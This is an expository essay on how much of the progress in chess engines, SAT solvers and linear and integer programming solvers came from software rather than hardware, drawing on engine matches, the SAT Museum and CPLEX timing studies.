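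Participants in the forum discussion *The future of computer chess* (Czub and others, 2025) drew opposite conclusions from the Fruit match, in which both engines used a single core of the same computer. Christopher Whittington argued that large memories and high speeds had made most of the software gains possible. Another participant replied that single-core speed had probably risen less than tenfold between 2005 and 2020, and that the 2020 engine would run well in the memory of a 2005 computer. He agreed that hardware had helped by letting developers test each change in large numbers of fast games, which Stockfish's volunteers now do on a shared network. Both can be right if the new hardware mattered mainly for developing engines.

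Kovaci, in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, gave Houdini 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds per move, and Stockfish nine seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. Another forum member, Martin Sedlak, pointed out that Houdini 6 was derived from Stockfish. In a separate tournament, Kovaci gave Houdini the same advantage against 20 modern engines, and Houdini scored 52.5% over the first 240 games. A factor of about 100 therefore seems typical of NNUE-era engines in very fast games, not just Stockfish.

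The speedup factor between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17 grows with the length of the game. When Stockfish 17 has ten seconds, Stockfish 14 needs about a minute to match it. When Stockfish 17 has a minute, the developers put the figure at 16 minutes. This second figure is an extrapolation, since the listed results stop at eight times as much time, where Stockfish 14 was still 7 to 46 points behind depending on the openings. In ten-second games, however, eight times as much time had put Stockfish 14 ahead, so the factor clearly rises. The newer version makes better use of extra time, and if a longer game stands in for a faster machine, this means it is better adapted to faster hardware. Hippke's factor of 32 comes from games of 30 seconds or less. He assumed that it would hold in longer games, but it may well be larger there.

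### Why playing relatives inflates ratings

Stockfish's developers rate each version by playing it against earlier ones, and by that measure version 13 was 631 points stronger than version 3. On a public rating list that covers many different engines, the gap was only 379 points.

Successive versions of an engine share most of their code, and therefore most of their strengths and weaknesses. If the newer version searches some kind of position slightly better, that advantage decides many of the games between them because little else separates the two. It decides fewer games against an unrelated engine, which differs in many other ways. The way Stockfish's developers select changes probably adds to this effect. They keep a change if it beats the version without it, so over the years they accumulate changes that work especially well against Stockfish.

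The match between versions 3 and 13 provides a check on the two figures. Eight times as much computing closed 189 points of the gap, or 63 points per doubling. Hippke compared this with both gaps and concluded that hardware explained 30–50% of the progress. But 32 times as much computing, or five doublings, closed the gap completely, so the last two doublings must have been worth 95 points each if the whole gap was 379 points, or 221 each if it was 631. Extra computing normally helps less as an engine gets stronger, so neither figure fits well, and 631 fits much worse. This is a good reason to prefer the comparison of five doublings against three, which doesn't depend on ratings.

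### Converting rating points into computing

Most new versions come with a rating gain and no measured speedup factor. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring returns to research, converts one into the other with the formula

$$S = e^{\Delta E / 142.987}$$

where $\Delta E$ is the gain in Elo points. This makes each doubling worth about 99 points.

Stockfish 18 appeared in January 2026. Stockfish's release announcement reports a gain of up to 46 points over version 17, and 46 divided by 142.987 is 0.322, so

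$$S = e^{0.322} \approx 1.4$$

By this formula, Stockfish 18 needs about 28% less computing than version 17 for the same strength. Its network now receives information about which pieces are under threat, and its search corrects evaluations using patterns it finds as it runs. The developers also rewrote code to use newer processor instructions, which wouldn't help an old machine. Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) was offering by early September, gained up to 44 points in Stockfish's own tests. By the same formula, the two releases' combined 90 points correspond to a factor of 1.9 in computing.

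The constant comes from measurements of very small speedups. According to the wiki, making Stockfish 1% faster adds 1.43 points in one-minute games. A 1% speedup raises the natural logarithm of speed by about 0.01, so the constant is 1.43 divided by 0.01, or 143. In ten-second games the same speedup adds 2.10 points, which would make the constant 210. The wiki recommends these figures only for speedups of less than about 5%, whereas the survey applies its constant to Stockfish's whole history.

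The formula poorly matches the speedup factors that testers have measured directly. For Stockfish 3 and 13, it gives 14 or 83, depending on which rating gap is used, while the measured factor was 32. Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 72 to 165 rating points, depending on the openings and the length of the game. For these gaps, the formula gives factors of 1.7 to 3.2, while the developers' own figures are 6 and 16.

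No other constant would work much better, because the value of a doubling varies with the engine and its speed. The tests on the Rebel website measured how many points several engines gained from twice the thinking time:

| Engine | 1 to 2 seconds per move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |
| Stockfish 11 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Stockfish 14 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |

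Part of the decline comes from draws. When Stockfish 14 had 16 seconds per move and its copy had eight, 89% of the games were drawn. In an example from the FAQ, an engine that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 is plainly better than its opponent, but its score of 58.5% makes it only about 60 points stronger. Developers now often start test games from positions that favour one side, which produces fewer draws and larger rating differences. This is why the announcements say "up to" 46 or 44 points.

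Thompson and colleagues mention one more rate. Deep Blue's designers expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling. The 46 points of Stockfish 18 could therefore mean very different speedup factors:

| Source of the rate | Points per doubling | Speedup factor for 46 points |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 at its slowest | 335 | 1.1 |
| The formula's constant | 99 | 1.4 |
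| Deep Blue's designers | 60 | 1.7 |
| Stockfish 14 at 8 to 16 seconds per move | 24 | 3.8 |
| Stockfish 8 at its fastest | 14 | 9.8 |

Stockfish 18 is much closer to Stockfish 14 than to the others, so 1.4 is probably too low for games at normal speeds. Any error in the constant also affects the survey's estimate of returns to research effort in Stockfish, which is about 0.83. Halving the constant would double that estimate.

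### Neural networks on old machines

Hippke also tried Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a much larger neural network than Stockfish's. It normally runs on a GPU, and it lost strength faster than Stockfish 8 as he moved it to slower machines without one. It could reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish 8 could reach the same rating with about half as much computation. Some older machines could not have run the larger networks. One commenter on Christiano's proposal said that even NNUE needs more memory than a computer had in 1997.

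Another commenter thought that neural networks undermined the whole experiment. His example was the Go program KataGo, which reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core while playing out only one line per move. Older Go programs can't match that even on large clusters. In a version-swap experiment, this would count as an enormous software speedup. But he argued that the search methods were old and that the gain came mainly from new hardware, which made it practical to train networks that nobody could have trained on the machines of 20 years earlier.

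Christiano answered that he wanted to know how much AI would improve if research on it grew enormously. Better network designs and training methods are part of that research, and he had seen no evidence that progress in them was unrelated to progress in other software. If doubling research effort had doubled performance in several fields, he would expect something similar for neural networks, though not with certainty.

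The commenter's point is a strong argument against using KataGo or recent versions of Stockfish to measure what better software could have done in 1995. It is weaker if the compute stock is frozen today, because that stock would include the GPUs needed for training. In that case, the main gap in the experiments is that they leave out the compute used to develop the engines. The developers of Stockfish 18, for example, can train its networks on more than 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated.

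### Whether chess was an easy choice

Christiano chose chess because it has a long history and a consistent measure of performance. A third commenter argued that these criteria were a source of bias, because a field with an unusually long history is one where progress has been unusually slow, and a smooth record means that no single breakthrough transformed it. For some other problems, he said, one paper had cut the computing required by 20 orders of magnitude, while for others nearly all the improvement had come from hardware. He concluded that the experiment's results would be useless for predicting progress in AI research without a reason to think that it resembles chess.

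Chess engines have improved smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked at the best program on the Swedish rating list each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of normal progress, and part of it came from the list's move to faster computers. The biggest jump since then came from NNUE, one of the most important ideas in the history of computer chess. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) lists a gain of about 130 points for Stockfish 12, the first version with the NNUE network, which is between two and three times the 45 to 50 points gained by each of the three previous versions.

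Christiano accepted that people choose board games partly because there is an obvious way to start programming them, and he thought the same was true of SAT and factoring. But he knew of very few breakthroughs of the kind the commenter described in problems people already cared about, because such breakthroughs had usually come before the problem mattered. He also thought that progress in machine learning, as in chess, was a slow accumulation of small tricks. He thought the main advantage of chess was that its measure of performance had stayed the same, while image recognition researchers kept moving on to harder tasks. He wanted similar experiments in other fields, including any with large breakthroughs, and was willing to pay for some of them.

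His reply explains the smoothness of chess progress better than its average pace, since a field can improve steadily and still be unusually fast or slow. In the experiments, the doubling time of chess software was about three and a half years on 1995 machines and about a year and a half between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. Grace's figures imply doubling times of roughly three years for SAT solvers in competitions and one year for some MILP solvers, so chess progress was not unusually fast or slow by comparison.

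## SAT solvers from three decades on the same machines

Two groups have compared old and new SAT solvers in detail. Fichte and colleagues used computers from 1999 and 2019 in their version-swap experiment. In *The SAT Museum* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues ran two decades of competition winners on identical computers from 2016. Nearly all the solvers in both experiments rely on clause learning, an idea from the 1990s.

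### Learning from a conflict

Suppose a formula contains these four clauses, along with many others:

- (not a or not c or d)
- (not a or not c or not d)
- (not a or c or d)
- (not a or c or not d)

The standard method of the early 1990s, DPLL (the initials of its inventors), guesses the value of one variable at a time and works out what follows. Suppose it guesses that a, b and c are all true. The first clause then forces d to be true, and the second forces it to be false. This is a conflict, so the solver goes back to its last guess and makes c false. The third and fourth clauses then conflict over d in the same way. The solver goes back to the guess before that, makes b false, and meets the same two conflicts again, although b had nothing to do with them. It drops the guess that a is true only after these four conflicts. With 20 irrelevant variables between a and c instead of one, it would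 meet the same pair of conflicts about a million times.

Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) traces each conflict back to the guesses that caused it. The first conflict above needed only a and c to be true, so the solver adds the clause (not a or not c) to the formula and jumps back to a, skipping b. With a still true, the new clause makes c false, and the third and fourth clauses cannot both be satisfied. This conflict depends only on a, so the solver adds the clause (not a) and never tries a true again, after two conflicts instead of two million.

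### Later additions to the method

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah proposed clause learning with their solver Grasp, whose 1997 version is in the Museum. Biere and colleagues report that most later winners kept the method and added to it.

Chaff (2001) made it much faster to detect when a clause forces a value, which a solver must do across what may be millions of clauses. A clause can force a value only when all but one of its literals (variables or their negations) are false, so Chaff watched just two literals in each clause and ignored the clause until one of them became false. Nearly every solver since has used these watched literals.

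Preprocessing simplifies the formula before the search begins. According to *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024), the most effective kind eliminates variables. In the paper's example, three clauses contain "not x" and two contain "x". Combining each of the three with each of the two gives six clauses without x. Two of these are always true and can be dropped, so four clauses replace the original five. A preprocessor of this kind helped win the 2005 competition. From 2009, winning solvers also simplified the formula during the search, which programmers call inprocessing.

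In a restart, the solver drops its current guesses but keeps the clauses it has learned. Rsat won in 2007 with very frequent restarts. Since 2016, winners have alternated between periods of frequent restarts, which suit formulas with no solution, and periods of rare restarts, which suit formulas with a solution. Around 2019 and 2020, CaDiCaL and Kissat added local search, which starts from a complete assignment and changes one variable at a time to reduce the number of unsatisfied clauses.

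### A tie between old and new

Fichte and colleagues called their experiment a Time Leap Challenge, in which new solvers on the old computer competed against old solvers on the new one. Besides the limit of 900 seconds for each of the 200 formulas, each solver had only 512 megabytes of memory. The revised version of February 2021 gives these counts of solved formulas:

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
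|---|---|---|
| Jerusat (2003) | 38 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift (2003) | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose (2016) | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 72 | 187 |

Glucose, the best new solver on the old computer, tied with Forklift, the best old solver on the new computer. Both solved 105 formulas, so better software and a better computer each added 62 to the 43 solved with old software on the old computer.

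The tie also gives a rough speedup factor. In 900 seconds per formula, Forklift needed the new computer to solve as many formulas as Glucose solved on the old one. At that level of performance, the software's speedup factor therefore equals the ratio of the two computers' speeds:

$$S(105) = \frac{v_{2019}}{v_{1999}}$$

The clock speeds were 2,600 and 467 megahertz, a ratio of 5.6. The true speed ratio is surely higher, because the newer processor does more per clock cycle and has much larger caches. Grace's rate for SAT competitions, about 1.24 times a year, would compound to a factor of 16 over the 13 years between Forklift and Glucose, which is a plausible speed ratio for these two machines. The tie measures software progress on the 1999 computer, where newer hardware did not help run the solvers. It also slightly favors hardware, because the computers were 20 years apart and the solvers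 only 13.

Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. They also wrote that the new solvers on the old computer "clearly" win on the best, average and worst result. Their own counts don't support the second statement:

| Comparison | New solvers, 1999 computer | Old solvers, 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Best solver | 105 | 105 |
| Average of three | 92 | 91 |
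| Worst solver | 72 | 71 |
| Solved by at least one of the three | 124 | 134 |

That is a draw, two wins by about one formula, and a loss by ten. "About equal" would be a fairer description, and the first conclusion still holds if "at least as much" includes a tie.

The stronger wording fits the original 2020 version, where the new solvers led by 106 to 93 on the best result and 94 to 80 on average. Two of the three old solvers in that version, Grasp and zChaff, were unreliable. Biere and colleagues called the experiment "bogus" and found that zChaff declared one unsolvable formula solvable within a tenth of a second, without making any guesses. They argued that counting such errors properly would make the new solvers look much better.

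For the revision, Fichte and colleagues checked the answers, dropped both solvers and added Jerusat and Forklift, which they had found through a project that preserves old solvers. They also ran the new computer at a lower, steadier clock speed. Forklift did well enough to erase the new solvers' 13-formula lead. Because the result depends so much on which old programs have survived, it can't show whether software or hardware was slightly ahead.

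### Solvers that need a modern computer

MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition, but it solved 115 fewer formulas on the old computer than on the new one. Glucose solved 83 fewer and CaDiCal 84 fewer. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation. They first suspected that MapleSat19 had run out of memory, but saw no sign of this. They then suggested other possible causes: data structures designed for large caches, the rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning on modern machines. Another solver, Lingeling, showed a similar weakness. Its 2019 version solved 8 fewer formulas than its 2013 version on the new computer, but 18 fewer on the old one.

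This looks like adaptation to hardware. On the 1999 computer, the 2019 champion solved 11 fewer formulas than the 2008 champion, MiniSat, which solved 83. Comparing the two champions therefore shows software progress from 2008 to 2019 only on the new computer, where the later one solved 14 more.

The gains from faster hardware also depended on software. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written solvers from several generations of the method in a uniform style, without hardware tricks. His plain backtracking solver solved 6 formulas on both the old computer and the new one, while his CDCL solver went from 30 to 98. If each extra variable doubles the work, a computer 16 times as fast can handle only four more variables. Forklift therefore solved 62 more formulas on the new computer only because clause learning already existed.

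The choice of formulas also matters. Fichte and colleagues wanted formulas that the old solvers could manage and that would fit on the old computer, so they excluded the very large ones from recent competitions. This limit probably helped the old solvers. The 200 formulas they used came from a collection drawn mostly from competitions after 2003. Developers had often used that collection to tune their solvers, which probably helped the new ones.

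### Competition winners on identical computers

The SAT Museum compares solvers from three decades on the same hardware. Biere and colleagues collected most of the competition winners since 2002, plus Grasp and the winner of the first competition in 1992. They gave each solver 5,000 seconds per formula on processors from 2016, with up to 127 gigabytes of memory. The formulas came from six competitions between 2002 and 2022.

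Getting the old programs to run took 9,758 lines of patches. Some old solvers had fixed limits on clause length and silently cut longer clauses short, which can change the answer. After the repairs, no two solvers contradicted each other on any formula in the six sets.

*The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) and their 2024 talk give exact counts. The last column covers 5,355 formulas from the competition's anniversary in 2022.

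| Solver | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | 19 | 14 | 831 |
| Grasp (1997) | 35 | 7 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 | 1,715 |
| BerkMin (2003) | 125 | 77 | 2,142 |
| SatELite with MiniSat (2005) | 156 | 148 | 2,598 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 | 3,027 |
| Glucose (2011) | 212 | 191 | 3,214 |
| MapleSAT (2016) | 217 | 237 | 3,570 |
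| Kissat (2020) | 242 | 276 | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | 245 | 284 | 3,953 |

Progress was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years. On the 2022 set, the winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 each solved 237 formulas. The 2019 winner solved 245, and then Kissat solved 276.

The causes of the jumps are harder to identify. Biere and colleagues link an early one, around 2006, to preprocessing, but their talks also include results for MiniSat's 2005 version without the SatELite preprocessor. Across eight benchmark sets, that version solved 984 formulas alone and 979 with SatELite. On the 2022 set, BerkMin solved 77 formulas, MiniSat alone solved 135, and MiniSat with SatELite solved 148, so most of the gain came without preprocessing. Preprocessing may have brought a clear benefit only once programmers had built it into the solver, as they did in MiniSat's 2008 version. Biere and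 colleagues attribute a later jump to local search, more aggressive variable elimination and periodically resetting the values that the solver tries first. They left a proper analysis of the causes to future work.

Some of the old solvers' low counts reflect limits other than speed. On the 2022 set, siege stopped before the time limit without an answer in 102 of its 400 runs. Its author wrote it for the smaller formulas and computer memories of 2003. A comparison on recent formulas and a large modern machine is therefore closer to the new-task measure than to the old-task one.

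The 2002 formulas are a better measure of progress on old tasks. BerkMin solved 48 of the 100 and the 2013 winner solved 77, but the 2022 winner solved only 80. Total running time on the solved formulas also changed little, falling from about 25,200 seconds for the 2013 winner to 23,500 for the 2022 winner. The remaining 20 formulas may be very hard. Developers may also have stopped working on formulas of this kind, which is the weakness Christiano saw in old-task measures.

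### The dispute over stagnation

Marques-Silva, in a 2019 talk, and Sakallah, in a 2023 seminar, both said that SAT solving had seen "no major performance breakthrough" in nearly two decades. Biere and colleagues set up the Museum partly to refute them. On the 2022 set, Kissat-MAB solved 3.7 times as many formulas as BerkMin on the same computers. Newer solvers outperformed older ones on every set, with minor exceptions.

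Progress slowed by this count. On the anniversary set, the number of formulas solved rose by 1,312 in the seven years from Chaff to MiniSat's 2008 version, or 187 a year, and by 926 in the next 13 years, or 71 a year. But the formulas still unsolved in 2008 were harder, so each later gain may have needed a larger speedup. Neither side measured how much longer an old solver would need to match a newer one, which is necessary to tell whether the speedup itself slowed.

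The Museum's counts are hard to reconcile with the claim about performance, but they are compatible with the narrower claim that no method since clause learning has changed the field as much. Performance matters more for progress on fixed hardware, and between 2005 and 2021 a long series of modest additions roughly doubled the number of 2022 formulas that solvers could handle.

### Whether the benchmarks favour newer solvers

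Laurent Simon, a co-founder of the modern competition series and co-author of Glucose, suggested that recent competitions choose formulas that favour recent solvers. He expected that the progress might not appear on the 2011 set, for example. Biere and colleagues replied that progress does appear there. The 2022 winner solved 17% more formulas than the 2011 winner on the 2011 set and 47% more on the 2022 set, which seems to give Simon some support. But the 2011 set left less room for improvement. The 2022 winner left 42% fewer formulas unsolved than the 2011 winner on the 2011 set (51, down from 88) and 43% fewer on the 2022 set (119, down from 209).

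Tuning is a more serious problem for comparisons between neighbouring years. Developers test their ideas on formulas from past competitions. The 2022 winner, a modified version of the 2021 winner, beat its predecessor by 290 to 284 on the 2021 formulas, which its developers could study in advance. On the 2022 formulas, which neither team had seen, the older solver was ahead by 284 to 281 in the Museum's runs. That year's whole apparent gain could be due to tuning or chance. Tuning can't explain the gains over decades so easily, because they show up on formulas from every period.

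Solver rankings also depended on which year's formulas were used. The 2023 competition winner combined CaDiCaL with a technique that adds new variables when this lets fewer clauses express the same constraints. In the Museum's runs, it solved 285 of the 2023 formulas, against 232 for the 2022 winner, but only 272 of the 2022 formulas, against 281. Even the 2019 version of CaDiCaL beat the winners of 2020, 2021 and 2022 on the 2023 formulas, although it lost to all three on the 2022 formulas.

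Competitors supply many of the formulas. According to the SAT Competition, 306 of the 400 formulas in 2023 were new submissions. Biere and colleagues suspected that several teams had submitted problems that suited their own techniques, and asked whether this had biased the result. The rules of the SAT Competition (2026) require each team to submit 20 new formulas, at least ten of which must take MiniSat more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. This excludes trivial and hopeless problems, but it also favors problems that are hard for an old solver and manageable for a new one, so benchmark sets chosen this way will tend to exaggerate progress since MiniSat.

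The Museum was written by people with an interest in the outcome. All of them have taken part in the competition or helped organize it, and Biere wrote several of the winning solvers. A reviewer raised this, and they listed it among the threats to their conclusion. They have published the solvers, patches and logs, so others can repeat the runs. The bigger weakness is that every formula came from the competition they were defending.

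### Uses where MiniSat still keeps up

Evidence of progress is more mixed outside the competition. Many programs run a SAT solver thousands of times on slightly different formulas, a practice called incremental solving. Biere and colleagues report that Stepan Kochemazov, Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva compared the winners from 2016 to 2020 with MiniSat on incremental solving for MaxSAT, where the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The newer solvers outperformed MiniSat on only two families of problems.

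Incremental use doesn't always cancel the gains. When Biere and two colleagues used solvers to find backbones, the variables that have the same value in every solution of a formula, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin. Bruno Dutertre tested the solvers of 2019 on problems about fixed-length binary numbers, which often arise when checking hardware and software. Newer solvers improved on MiniSat, but the competition's second-best solver came seventh in his tests.

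A new solver saves the most time when a single hard formula takes a long time to solve. If each call is short, elaborate preprocessing may take more time than it saves. MaxSAT users who switched from MiniSat to a 2020 champion could have seen almost none of the progress that the Museum recorded, even on the same computer.

### The competitions since 2024

On the Museum's computers, a new version of Kissat solved 301 of the formulas from 2022 in May 2024, 25 more than the 2020 version. It then won all three categories of that year's main track, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024). The runners-up were derived from earlier Kissat versions.

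The 2025 main track had 400 formulas and the usual limit of 5,000 seconds. Among human-written solvers (AI agents have since produced others), Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, list these as the top three:

| Solver | Formulas solved | Average time in seconds, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AE-Kissat-MAB | 327 | 2,265 |
| Kissat-public | 321 | 2,423 |
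| Kissat-VSA | 317 | 2,478 |

The last column, which determines the ranking, counts each unsolved formula as 10,000 seconds, twice the time limit. The winner's lead came from formulas that have a solution. It solved 173 of these, and its penalized average on them was 716 seconds, about half of Kissat-public's 1,397 seconds.

These totals can't extend the Museum's table, because the competition had moved to different machines with 30 gigabytes of memory instead of 128, and some runs crashed when they reached 20 gigabytes. Modern solvers, unlike early ones, must also supply a proof when they report that a formula has no solution. If the checking program runs out of time, the formula counts as unsolved. Counts of solved formulas therefore leave out a large gain in reliability since zChaff.

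In 2026 the winner of the main track paired Kissat with Satsuma, a program that looks for symmetries. For example, if a delivery problem has ten identical lorries, swapping two of them gives essentially the same plan, and a solver can waste a lot of time ruling out each version separately. Satsuma adds constraints that exclude many of the duplicates. Anders et al. (2026) found in *Satsuma* that the program sped up Kissat on formulas from an earlier competition.

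Every main-track winner from 2020 to 2026 used Kissat or CaDiCaL in some form. According to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026), the competition gave Biere an award in 2026 for open-source solvers that many winners were built on. Sharing code lets each team start from the best existing solver and add one idea, so the competition now mostly compares variations on one design.

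The 2026 results also show how little extra computing can buy with today's methods. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), by the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob, gives the best result in each track:

| Track | Time limit | Maximum computing per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One core | 5,000 seconds | 5,000 core-seconds | 276 |
| 32 cores | 1,000 seconds | 32,000 core-seconds | 300 |
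| 800 cores | 200 seconds | 160,000 core-seconds | 301 |

If the three tracks used the same formulas, solvers with 32 times as much computing solved only 9% more of them. A single core 32 times as fast would probably do better, because parallel solvers duplicate some of their work and the 800-core runs had only 200 seconds to finish.

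## Linear and integer programming solvers

For decades, companies that sell LP and MILP solvers have timed old versions of their products on newer machines. Their records include a 43,000-fold software gain in linear programming between 1988 and 2003. A later study found a ninefold gain between 2001 and 2020. Part of the difference is a real slowdown, and part comes from how researchers chose test problems and averaged results.

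### What a solver does

Suppose a bakery has £24,000 and six square metres for new ovens. A tall oven costs £6,000, takes up one square metre and earns £5,000 a year. A wide oven costs £4,000, takes up two square metres and earns £4,000. With $x$ tall ovens, $y$ wide ones and money in thousands, the bakery wants to maximize $5x + 4y$ within these limits:

$$6x + 4y \le 24, \qquad x + 2y \le 6, \qquad x, y \ge 0$$

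If the bakery could buy fractions of an oven, this would be an LP. The possible plans form a four-sided region on a graph, and at least one of its corners is a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to neighbouring corner as long as earnings rise. Starting from no ovens, it goes to (4, 0), which earns 20, then to (3, 1.5), which earns 21, and stops because the next corner earns only 12. A variant called dual simplex starts from a plan that earns too much because it breaks some limit, and repairs the broken limits one by one. This is useful for solving a problem again after adding a limit.

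Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, go through the middle of the region. They start at a point such as (1, 1), penalize closeness to an edge, and gradually weaken the penalty so that the point moves towards the best corner. Each step requires solving a large system of equations, but the methods take few steps. They stop near the corner, so solvers usually then run a procedure called crossover to reach it.

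The bakery has to buy whole ovens, which makes the problem a MILP. Rounding the 1.5 wide ovens up to two exceeds the budget, and rounding down to one earns only 19. Branch-and-bound instead splits the problem in two. With at least two wide ovens, the best LP plan is (2, 2), which earns 18. With at most one, the best plan is 3⅓ tall ovens and one wide one, so the solver splits again. With at least four tall ovens, the best plan is (4, 0), which earns 20, and with at most three, no plan earns more than 19. These five LPs are enough to prove that 20 is the best possible.

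With a cutting plane, the solver needs two LPs. Halving both sides of the money limit gives $3x + 2y \le 12$. Adding the space limit gives $4x + 4y \le 18$, so the bakery can buy at most 4.5 ovens, or 4 whole ones. The new limit $x + y \le 4$ removes the plan (3, 1.5) but no plan with whole ovens, and the next LP gives (4, 0).

Presolve simplifies a problem before the main work starts. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) gives an example in which the solver must maximize $x + y$ subject to $2x + 2y \le 1$, where $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers, possibly negative. The left side is always even, so presolve can replace the constraint with $x + y \le 0$, and the answer is 0. Branch-and-bound alone would never finish, because after every split at least one subproblem still has an LP answer of one half, at values of $x$ and $y$ further and further from zero.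 A customer's model with only 44 constraints had the same flaw, and the solver had made no progress on it after 1.4 days and 32 million branches.

### The model behind the 43,000-fold claim

Robert Bixby co-founded CPLEX, whose solver of the same name first appeared in 1988, and later Gurobi, now its main rival. In November 2002 he started the first version of CPLEX on a production-planning LP with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. He gave several talks while it was still running. All three times below come from a 2 GHz Pentium 4:

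| Version | Time | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| CPLEX 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| CPLEX 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The figure became famous in a different form. *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report to the US President by his science advisers, cites the mathematician Martin Grötschel for a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. The report splits this 43-million-fold gain into a factor of 1,000 from faster processors and a factor of 43,000 from better algorithms. The 82-year figure is almost certainly Bixby's run scaled to a 1988 machine, since 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 is 81.6 years.

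The measurement is sound, but it covers a single model. Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) gives an average LP speedup of 3,300 times over a whole test set from 1988 to 2004, a thirteenth of the famous figure. Machines became 1,600 times faster over the same period, so software accounts for 52% of the combined speedup, measured in doublings. The 3,300 figure is slightly high because it uses the fastest of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier for each model. A user who didn't know which would be fastest could run all three side by side, but on one processor that would reduce the speedup to about 1,100 times.

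On other models, the speedups came at different times. Slides from the Zuse Institute Berlin (ZIB, 2009) list an LP for planning the next day's operations that the 1988 version of CPLEX took more than 40 hours to solve. The 1994 version took 18 minutes and the 2004 version took 12, so nearly all the gain came in the first six years. Bixby's model, by contrast, became about 90 times faster to solve between 1997 and 2003 alone.

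Gains in solver speed can come from a change of algorithm. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, reports that CPLEX 3.0 took 27,765 seconds to solve an airline's fleet-assignment problem with primal simplex, 1,400 with barrier, and 273 with dual simplex and a better rule for choosing the next corner. The slowest run took about 100 times as long as the fastest, using the same version of the program on the same workstation. Dual simplex dates from 1954, but until around 1990 solvers used it almost only inside branch-and-bound.

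### Twelve versions of CPLEX

In late 2007 Bixby ran a larger test of MILP software, comparing twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real-world problems. He used identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds. Multiplying the average speedups between successive versions gave a total speedup of more than 29,000 times, or about 1.9 times a year. This is close to the yearly doubling that Grace recorded for some solvers.

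CPLEX 6.5 alone produced more than a tenfold gain in 1998. Researchers had published about thirty years of work on cutting planes and related ideas, and commercial solvers had used almost none of it. The developers set out to include as much as they could. A backlog like that can produce a large jump only once, so the average gain for 1991–2007 is a poor guide to what a typical year of research contributes.

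The multiplication is also a problem. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly and found an average speedup of only 68-fold. Lodi's figure is too low, because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the 30,000-second time limit, and unfinished runs were counted as 30,000 seconds even if they might have taken years.

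Bixby's estimate may well be too high. He compared each pair of versions on the problems that at least one of them could solve, so harder problems entered the test as the software improved. Suppose a second version is ten times faster than the first, but only on easy problems. A third is ten times faster than the second, but only on an equal number of hard problems, which the second had just failed to finish in time. The first comparison gives a speedup of 10, and the second gives 3.2, the geometric mean of 1 and 10. Their product is 32, although no problem became more than ten times faster to solve.

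In 2017 Bixby extended the series with seven versions of Gurobi, bringing the total speedup to over 1.3 million times, or 1.8 times a year. He told his audience that current software on a 1991 machine would beat 1991 software on a current machine by a factor of about 300. This figure was calculated from the multiplied speedups rather than measured by running the two combinations, and modern solvers won't start on machines that old.

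### The best solvers of 2001 and 2020

For each problem, Koch and colleagues compared the fastest time from the leading old solvers with the fastest time from the leading new ones, as if a user had access to all of them. The old solvers were CPLEX 7 (2000), Xpress 14 (2002) and, for LPs only, MOSEK 3 (2003). The new ones were CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 and Xpress 8.11, plus MOSEK 8.1 and COPT 1.4 for LPs. No user can always guess which solver will be fastest, but the choice matters a lot. In tests for a 2010 problem library, the three main commercial solvers were about equally fast on average but differed in speed by up to 1,000 times on individual problems.

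To measure the hardware gain, Koch and colleagues needed a program that hadn't changed. They used CPLEX's code for minimum-cost network flow, which takes the same number of steps in the old and new versions. On 16 problems, it averaged 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III and 56 seconds on a modern desktop processor, a speedup factor of about 20. When other work kept the modern processor's remaining cores busy, the average rose to 121 seconds, which reduces the factor to less than ten. A second test, with the old barrier code on 33 LPs, gave a speedup factor of 21.

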